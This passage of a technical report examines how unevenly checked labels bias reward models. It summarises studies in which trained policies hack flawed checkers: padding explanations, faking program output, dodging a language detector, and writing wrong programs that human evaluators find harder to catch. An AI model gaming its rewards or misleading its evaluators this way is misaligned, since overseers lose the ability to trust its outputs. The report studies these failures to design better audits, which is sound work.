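and the fitted reward difference changes by

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

If a fifth of the judgments shift by 15 percentage points, f·δ is 0.03. A 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward difference rises from 0 to 0.12. A three-point shift changes the reward difference more when the preference is already strong, so a fall from 90% to 87% lowers it by 0.30. The pooled patch labels also fit this formula, with p₀ = 0.9, f = 0.8 (the share of quick judgments), and δ = −0.5.

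The number of labels doesn't appear in either formula. With 600 pooled labels, the standard error of the fitted difference is about 0.08. With 60,000 it is about 0.008, but the estimate is still centred on 0 instead of 2.20.

Correlation between evaluators doesn't change the size of the bias either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These evaluators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones, which makes the average preference harder to measure but leaves the shift f·δ the same.

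Random errors don't average out when one output is clearly better, because they lower its preference rate more often than they raise it. If evaluators reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, a true preference rate of 90% becomes 74%, and the reward difference shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The better output still gets the higher reward, so random errors are less harmful than a consistent preference for polish. But if the team checks chat carefully and skims patches, a difference in patch quality will produce a smaller reward difference than an equally large difference in chat quality.

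Whether stress biases preference data is an open question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of strain among annotators, but it comes mainly from content moderation, and they present the effect on preference labels as a hypothesis to test. One sign of bias would be verdicts that drift during long sessions, even after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. The effect of hurried checking is easier to measure, because the team can check a random sample of the quick labels in depth.

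### From skewed data to skewed scores

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward models respond to five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the human preference. The researchers scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection.

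The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences but at −0.12 with people's.

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one answer used list formatting, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the longer answer similarly wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

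Part of this amplification comes from turning a preference rate into a score. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18. But a reward model that has learned this difference scores the version with jargon higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal, not 54.4% of the time.

However, the size of the imbalance did not predict the size of the bias. List formatting had a larger imbalance than jargon, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the formatting pairs, because people often liked the lists too. Jargon had a small imbalance but one of the highest rates of disagreement. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because for most features each evaluator spent only three or four minutes on a pair. The study supports a link between skewed data and skewed rewards, but it did not measure how carefully evaluators had checked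 the training comparisons.

The researchers reduced the bias by training the reward models further on comparisons designed to break the pattern. For example, they rewrote losing answers to include more jargon and still labelled the original winner as better. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not overvalued those last two features to begin with, so the new comparisons overcorrected.

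*Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing comparisons and changes their weights. It measures how the reward model's behaviour changes when individual training pairs count for more or less, chooses weights that should reduce the bias, and retrains the model. Both repairs require the team to know which feature is causing the bias, so random deep checks are more useful for finding a bias that nobody has thought of.

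### What it costs to correct quick labels

The estimator that combines quick judgments with weighted corrections can also remove the bias in the patch example. With a 20% chance of a deep check, each correction counts five times. On average, the estimate is

40% + 0.2 × (90% − 40%)/0.2 = 90%

which gives the true reward difference of 2.20. In training, this means counting the quick label once on every pair. On a deeply checked pair, the team adds the deep label with a weight of 5 and subtracts the quick label with the same weight.

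The drawback is a large increase in variance. Suppose the team has 250 of these pairs and deeply checks about 50, and that a quick judgment doesn't help predict the deep check's verdict. The two verdicts then differ on 58% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 250 labels | 50% | 3.2 points |
| Add weighted corrections | 90% | 9.8 points |
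| Use only the 50 deep checks | 90% | 4.2 points |

Pooling gives the smallest standard error, but its estimate is off by 40 points. The weighted corrections remove that bias, but about one time in seven they give a preference rate above 100%, which no reward difference can produce. When the quick judgments are this poor, the team does better to discard them and train only on the deep checks.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, ask whether it is better to leave some of the bias in. They prove that, apart from a special case, the variance of an unbiased correction has a minimum set by the number of trusted labels, however many cheap labels the team adds. Their method applies only a fraction a of the correction. With plentiful cheap labels, the best fraction is

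a = B²/(B² + V)

where B is the bias of training on cheap labels alone and V is the lowest variance that an unbiased method can reach. Frankel and colleagues apply this to each step of training, but it works in the same way for a simple preference rate. With 50 deep checks, the lowest standard error in the patch example is 4.2 points. If the quick labels are off by 50 points, a is 0.99 and the team should correct them almost completely. If they are off by only 2 points, a is 0.18, because a full correction would add more noise than the bias it removes.

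The researchers tested the method on Skywork comparisons, using trusted labels for 5% of them and labels from other models for the rest. They trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Cheap labels' agreement with trusted ones | Trusted labels only | Pooled labels | Unbiased correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
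| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling helped when the untrusted labels were fairly accurate and did harm when they were poor, as the patch example suggests. How much of an advantage partial correction has is less certain. Labels that agree with the trusted ones half the time should contain no useful information, yet accuracy was five points higher with them than with trusted labels alone. The extra labels may have helped by limiting overfitting, or some of the differences may be due to chance.

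### When the mix of comparisons is wrong

A reward model can also go wrong on perfectly labelled data if it has to use the same feature for different kinds of comparison. For example, a very simple reward model might score outputs only on how polished they are. If careful evaluators prefer the more polished output in 80% of chat comparisons but only 10% of patch comparisons, the model's weight on polish depends on how common patches are in the training set.

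| Training set | Labels favouring the polished output | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% patches, as in the stream | 66% | 0.66 |
| 5% patches, as under the classical allocation rule | 76% | 1.18 |
| 50% patches | 45% | −0.20 |

The classical rule samples few patches because they take a long time to check, so a reward model trained on that sample puts too much weight on polish. A rule that selects many patches for training can make that weight negative. Counting each comparison in inverse proportion to its chance of selection restores that weight to 0.66 on average.

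Even that weight is a compromise that suits neither chat nor patches well. A reward model that could detect working code, or treat polish differently in chat and in code, would fit both types. The mix of comparisons would then mainly affect how precisely the model learned each type. A skewed mix therefore does more harm when the reward model is less flexible.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, build this weighting into the choice of labels:

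1. When an unlabelled item arrives, calculate a probability p of buying its label from what earlier labels have revealed.
2. Buy the label with that probability.
3. If you buy it, give it a weight of 1/p in training.

The weighted training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the labels, then equals the average loss over the whole stream in expectation. If p never falls below some minimum, the learner eventually finds the best model of the type it is using. But a low minimum can greatly increase the number of labels needed. The general guarantee allows up to 2/p² times as many as ordinary learning needs, where p is the minimum, or 200 times as many with a minimum of 10%.

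Their method avoids most of this problem by setting p according to how much the remaining plausible models disagree about an item. A label gets a large weight only when those models would all fit it about equally well, so the weight hardly affects the choice between them. In their experiments, the method needed substantially fewer labels than ordinary learning. The reduction is smaller when even the best model makes many mistakes, as a reward model would on ambiguous comparisons.

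Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapt the weights to the more common case in which a team picks comparisons from a fixed pool and never picks the same one twice. If the pool has N comparisons and the team will label M of them, the label it buys in position m gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1]

where q is the chance that the team would pick that comparison at that point. Under random selection every weight is 1. In a pool of 600 with 50 labels to buy, a first pick that was twice as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.54, and one that was half as likely gets 1.92.

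The weights improved linear regression, where unusual points pull the whole line towards them. They also removed the bias from estimates of a neural network's error. But when Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks to classify images, the weights didn't improve the networks and often made them slightly worse.

The researchers explain this result by two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Active selection favours difficult examples, which raises the training loss. The weights remove the effect of selection, so it no longer offsets the overfitting. The researchers therefore recommend the weights mainly for models that overfit little, for very unbalanced data, and for measuring a finished model's accuracy.

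It is uncertain which of these results applies to reward models. The image networks had about 80,000 parameters, while a typical reward model has billions but may be trained on each comparison only once or twice. If a team trains only the final layer, the reward model is closer to linear regression, so correction may help it more. A team could train with and without the weights and compare the two models on a random set of deeply checked comparisons. If the test set isn't random, it should be weighted, since a biased test could favour the wrong model.

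The correction is harder when users decide which outputs get feedback. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study training on actions such as copying an answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. If they like 60% of both kinds but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones, the copying rates are 30% and 3%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would learn that the conversational replies are far worse. The researchers estimate from the data how likely users are to give feedback, which introduces another source of error. A team that chooses its own deep checks can avoid this error by recording the probability of each check.

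Similar weights can help when the outputs themselves change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights old comparisons to match what the current policy produces.

### When the team drops comparisons

Teams often drop comparisons they can't settle, which can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes how removing ties cut a dataset from 3,600 comparisons to 1,220.

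There is a reasonable case for leaving out ambiguous comparisons, but dropping real ties can exaggerate how much better one type of answer is. In a simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced the preference rates of some training pairs with values between 40% and 60%, and the more pairs it changed, the worse the choices based on the resulting reward model became. However, the simulation replaced clear preferences with ambiguous ones, whereas a real near-tie is evidence that two outputs are about equally good. Suppose evaluators prefer one type of answer in 30% of comparisons, prefer the other in 10%, and call the rest ties. Dropping the ties gives a preference of 75% and a reward difference of 1.10, while counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60% and 0.41.

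Dropping comparisons because they take too long to check is more dangerous, since the checking time may depend on which output is better. Suppose the more polished patch is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and tests always confirm this within an hour. In the other 40, it has a hidden bug, which testers find within an hour in only 10. If the team drops the 30 unsettled pairs, the polished patch wins 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. The fitted reward difference in its favour is then 1.79 instead of 0.41, even though every remaining label is correct.

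Weighting the pairs by their original chance of selection can't fix this, because all 100 had the same chance. The team needs results for some of the pairs it dropped. It could choose 10 of the 30 unsettled pairs at random, pay for whatever testing they need, and count each result three times. On average, that would restore the 60% preference for a third of the cost of settling all 30.

### The same problem in medical testing

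Medical researchers met this problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests. To measure a test's accuracy, they need to know who has the disease, but the definitive check may be a biopsy or another procedure that doctors avoid in patients who seem healthy. Partial verification bias occurs when the result of the test being evaluated affects who gets the definitive check. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain it using an example of 500 patients screened for cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

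| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan had flagged 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of the five missed cancers represents ten. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. Correction also raises the scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients it cleared, from 58% to 91%.

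Suppose a team skims 500 comparisons, then deeply checks 75 of the 100 skims it doubts and 40 of the 400 it is confident in. If it finds 50 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, low confidence seems to identify 91% of the errors. Adjusted for the different checking rates, the figure is closer to 57%, and the rest of the errors are among the skims that looked safe.

This mistake was common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found verification bias in 54%.

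Another version of the problem arises when doctors use different definitive tests for different patients. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if patients who test positive on the initial test get a better definitive test than those who test negative, the initial test looks too accurate in both groups. A team would make the same mistake if it ran tests on patches with uncertain initial judgments but only had someone reread those with confident ones.

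The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of who gets a biopsy is unrelated to who has cancer. Doctors break this assumption if they also order biopsies because of symptoms. The same problem arises if evaluators pick which confident skims to test by how odd they look. A team can avoid it by having a program choose at random within each group.

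A valid correction can still be very imprecise. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. In a simulation of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive test, Cronin and Vickers found that the corrected measure of accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 patients. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 77% of the time.

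### When no correction is possible

Inverse-probability weighting fails if some comparisons have no chance of a deep check, because it would divide by zero. This can happen if the team escalates only comparisons below a fixed confidence threshold, or if it has no expert in some programming language. Farquhar and colleagues show that their estimator then leaves out the loss on those comparisons, as though the reward model had fitted them perfectly.

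Without further assumptions, the team can only calculate limits on the correct patch's win rate. If a fifth of the patch pairs have no chance of a deep check and the correct patch wins 90% of the rest, its overall win rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The corresponding reward difference is between 0.94 and 2.44, and checking more of the other pairs would not narrow that range. The team could assume that the unchecked pairs resemble the checked ones, but it has no data to test this.

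The safeguard is the same as for escalation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest changing a rule that always picks the highest-ranked item so that it picks one at random with a small fixed probability.

Random selection also can't correct errors in the deep checks themselves. If the test suite never has two users save at once, a patch that fails in that situation will pass every deep check, and the corrected reward model will still favour it.

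## What happens when a model is trained on unevenly checked rewards?

A biased reward model does more damage once a developer trains a policy against it, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. The mistakes that evaluators miss in quick judgments then become more common than they were when the team set its checking budget.

The usual training objective is average reward minus τ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/τ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a policy starts by writing ten correct patches for every one that is polished but broken. As in the earlier example, hurried evaluators prefer the broken kind 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

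| Weight on the penalty (τ) | Broken patches as a share of the two kinds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 85% |

The reward model has the same bias in every row, and only the strength of training differs. A team that measured its errors before training would plan for the 9%. With the true reward difference of 2.20 in favour of working patches, training at τ = 1 would instead cut the broken share to about 1%.

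### Effort moves towards what the reward measures

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that paying for the parts of a job that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less of other teaching. Their model explains why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. AI developers can't do the same, because a policy learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output.

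Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. They assume that an output has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the policy responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to spend. The policy then behaves as if each quality had this weight:

λ·r + (1 − λ)·w if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)·w if it does not

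Here w is how much the developer values the quality, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the policy's behaviour.

Suppose a patch has two equally valuable qualities, readable code and safe saving when two users act at once, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal policy would spend half its effort on each. Now suppose the evaluation covers only readability and gives it its true weight. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 for readability and 0.5 for safe saving, and readability gets 80% of the effort. If λ is 0.8, readability gets 96%.

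Wang and Huang propose dividing each of these weights by w to predict, before deployment, which qualities a policy will neglect. For many reward models, a developer could calculate r from how the score responds to small changes. But someone has to list the qualities first, so a type of bug nobody has thought of won't appear in the ranking. The developer also has to estimate λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation. The paper contains no experiments.

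Its boldest claim is that coverage falls towards zero as developers give an AI agent more tools. With T tools, Wang and Huang assume that there are at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

qualities to check: one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the fraction of pairs that do. If every pair interacts and a team can afford to check five qualities per tool, it covers 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred.

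This depends on evaluation spending growing more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang argue that it nearly always does, since connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, while testing it with all the others costs more and more. The assumption about pairs is less convincing. They defend it by noting that if α were zero, the tools would be independent and there would be little reason to combine them. But in an intermediate case, where each tool interacts with only four others however many tools there are, there are three qualities per tool, and a budget for five per tool covers them all.

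One test can also cover many interactions. Wang and Huang reply that a single score for a whole task gives the policy only one dimension of feedback. But in their model, the developer's overall objective is also a single number, and a policy trained on it would divide its effort ideally. The score only has to fall when a quality gets worse, and a test that runs the whole task can have such a score, though only for the situations it includes.

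Even when coverage falls, the harm may not grow. An evaluation that covered nothing would leave every weight at (1 − λ)·w, and the policy would again divide its effort ideally, which contradicts the proof's assumption that lower coverage always means more distortion. The table extends the square-root example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ at 0.5, and shows the share of achievable value lost.

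| Qualities covered | Loss if each covered quality keeps its true weight | Loss if the evaluation's total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The last column is probably closer to real training, because developers tend to optimise just as hard when the reward covers fewer qualities. The danger is that all of that optimisation then goes into the few qualities that someone checks.

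### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how this happens during training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a policy directly on a checker's verdicts. The researchers assume that the checker accepts every correct output but also accepts some wrong ones. If p is the share of outputs it accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then

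correct outputs = p(1 − q)

accepted errors = pq

The reward depends only on p. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of outputs and a fifth of those are wrong, so 48% of all outputs are correct. If training raises acceptance to 70% and q to 25%, correctness rises to 52.5%. If q rises to 40% instead, correctness falls to 42%, although the reward has gone up by just as much. Correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

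The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

To find out when q grows, the researchers look at how training changes the policy's parameters. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Each is the direction of change that makes that kind of output more likely fastest. The share of errors grows when

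(h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

The second term can't be negative, and it increases with q because more of the reward goes to errors that are already common. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. For instance, a policy that learns to write tidier code will write fewer patches that fail immediately, but tidy patches with hidden bugs may increase even more than correct ones. The first term can also be negative enough to keep errors from spreading.

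In the simplest case, with one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each, q grows exactly when accepted errors are already more common than correct outputs. The starting share also mattered in Moya and colleagues' simulations with a simple policy. When half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose at first and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it rose until the simulation ended. In the 30% case, a team that tested the policy early in training, found it improving, and stopped checking would miss the later decline.

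### Why the checker's own record cannot reveal its errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect the problem from training logs if it uses only the checker's verdicts and what training produces from them.

The proof compares two possible worlds, a first in which every output the checker accepts is correct and a second in which some accepted outputs are wrong. Training starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices in both worlds, so the policy writes the same first output. The checker doesn't use the true answer, so it gives that output the same verdict. The policy then makes the same update and writes the same second output, and so on. The two logs are identical, so an alarm that goes off in the second world also goes off in the first, where every accepted output is correct.

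The same reasoning rules out two weaker guarantees. A team may know that some accepted outputs are wrong, but it can't be sure which ones, because the same logs are consistent with any particular output being right or wrong. An adjustment based only on the logs also can't guarantee fewer errors without reducing the number of correct outputs, because the outputs it suppresses could be the correct ones. This applies to the KL penalty too, since it uses only the policy and the reward.

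These results are about guarantees, and some monitors will still work in practice. A reviewer who knows that two users may save a file at once can tell that a patch is incorrect if it fails in that situation. But that knowledge comes from outside the checker, and more verdicts from the same checker won't supply it, just as more skims don't remove an error they all share.

### Correcting training with audits

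An audit reveals whether an accepted output is actually correct. Changing the parameters to make the audited errors less likely can also make correct outputs less likely, because the two often share features. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, both became less likely at first.

Their method, projected audit correction, avoids this in two steps:

1. Calculate the direction that reduces the audited errors fastest.
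2. Remove the part of it that would speed up or slow down the growth of acceptance.

Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so if the correction doesn't change how fast the total probability of accepted outputs grows, any probability it takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones.

The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh ordinary training. Let λ now be its strength and v the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, after the second step. Errors become less common and correct outputs more common when

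λ × |v|² > rate at which ordinary training increases accepted errors

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every error the policy currently makes. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as the rest. The team still has to keep auditing, because the right direction changes as the policy does. The guarantee can also fail if the checker rejects some correct outputs, since the policy may stop producing them while the correction is working.

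Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the reward depended only on the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40% were rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

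| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 2.2% |
| Checker, with a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 95.2% |
| Checker, with all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% |

The checker accepted 99.4% of the outputs from the policy trained on its verdicts alone. The experiment is strong evidence that audits can reverse reward hacking, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had put one easily learned type of error into the starting examples, and every audit was correct, so auditing a quarter of the outputs was enough to reveal the pattern. Many rare bugs would be harder to find. Audits also took no effort here, whereas auditing a quarter of 256 accepted patches would take 64 hours if each deep check took an hour.

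### Evidence from human evaluators

Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents make their outputs harder to evaluate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already looked for this effect with human evaluators, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model against two reward models, one based on judgments of arguments in this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. The researchers rewarded the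 model when its programs passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot had usually written only two or three simple tests.

Thirty-five people judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers compared the verdicts on answers with answers that people had agreed on without a time limit, and the verdicts on programs with the results of the benchmark's full set of tests. The false-positive rate in the table is how often evaluators approved a wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

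| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings. The evaluators didn't reduce their effort. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were more complex and used fewer helper functions, which made them harder to follow. These programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs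 typically failed the first one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the story results. They found that the training code had cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens on average to under 500. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When they reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

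The critics then repeated one of the three settings, the general reward model on stories, with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and there was no reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but there was still no reward hacking, so the shortened stories can't fully explain the original reward hacking. The critics didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

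*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it. That defence makes the story results relevant to very shallow checking, where the evaluator lacks the information needed to reach the right verdict, but doesn't make them evidence about training with reasonable checks.

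The programming results are more robust. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, and here the reward closely matched how the evaluators checked programs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is therefore reasonable evidence that training on a few simple tests makes wrong programs harder for people to catch. The size of the effect in current models is unknown.

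### Which errors do the most damage?

Random errors are often surprisingly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why with a simple model of RLVR. Let

J = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Training still moves towards correct outputs when J is positive, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, and towards wrong outputs when J is negative. A checker that randomly accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so with enough training the policy should end up in the same place as with a perfect checker. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python code, training reversed direction as predicted when J changed sign.

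Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter model learning to program. They trained the model by comparing several programs for the same problem, and they reversed all the test results for randomly chosen problems. Reversing 20% of problems lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, although the loss could have been almost 3 points given the uncertainty. Reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and performance dropped sharply at 40%. Reversing a problem's results pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so at 20% the average push is still in the right direction but has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength.

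This tolerance depends on the errors being new each time. Plesner and colleagues note that their random reversals don't represent a checker with a persistent blind spot. When they replaced the tests with an AI judge that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what kinds of mistakes they made.

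Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested persistent checker errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then added one consistent mistake at a time to the checker.

When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers, the policy usually learned to avoid the rejections. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still learned arithmetic, but they learned it later.

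Wrongly accepting answers was worse. A checker that accepted answers that were merely close was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the full reward, which left little signal for further improvement, and the policy's accuracy levelled off. Accuracy also levelled off below the normal result when the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and it fell almost to zero when the word was "python". In the "python" case, the policy had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output.

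The results differed because outputs that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, while the ones that imitated Python did not. In further experiments with three-word phrases, Egashira and colleagues found that training collapsed when a phrase was common at the start of training and appeared mainly in worse answers. Phrases that were rare and appeared in worse answers tended to disappear. By the same logic, a skim that overrates patches with detailed comments may only slow progress, because good programmers also write comments. A skim that overrates patches that hide error messages could do much more harm.

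The checker's error rate before training didn't predict the result. When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, training plateaued. When it accepted errors in only one direction, the range of wrong answers it accepted was half as wide, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could calculate exactly which ones had caused the decision. The researchers trained the same starting model with different flawed checkers and used the program to score the results. The starting model scored 0.731 before training.

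| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Random error in 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random error in 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing enough features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The two scores in each row of the table come from separate runs. The last checker in the table was the most misleading. It reported a score of 0.940 in the run that ended at 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations. In one case, the policy cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker that looked only at the decision soon gave every output the maximum score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

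Random errors did more harm here than in Plesner's experiments, partly because they affected far more outputs. The checker had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it misread at least one in about 80% of explanations. Plesner and colleagues also found that random errors in individual outputs or tests were more harmful than reversing all of a problem's results together.

The missing rule did no measurable harm, because the checker still ranked nearly all pairs of explanations correctly. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. With a rule missing, this happened 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 21% for the checker that ignored padding. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored explanations too high on average did more damage than those that scored them too low, since the policy could learn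 to produce whatever they overrated.

In ten further runs with other models and software, the checker that ignored padding always led to a lower true score than the exact one, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of them. But the loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and several planned tests did not reveal why the loss was smaller.

A missing rule can still be harmful elsewhere, for example when a test suite never has two users save at once. Before training, a team could thoroughly check a few dozen pairs, including some with an output deliberately made polished but wrong, and count how often its quick evaluators prefer the worse output. This would be more informative than an overall error rate, though it can only reveal weaknesses that the pairs test.

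Occasional use of a perfect checker also helped in Egashira's arithmetic experiments, though how much depended on the type of error. When the flawed checker had caused a plateau, using the perfect one at every tenth step restored most of the lost accuracy. The policy usually kept the behavior that the flawed checker wrongly rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then gave every output the same reward, so almost all of the learning came from the perfect one. When the flawed checker had caused a collapse, using the perfect one at every tenth step only delayed it, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step.

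## Where should expensive checks go during reinforcement learning?

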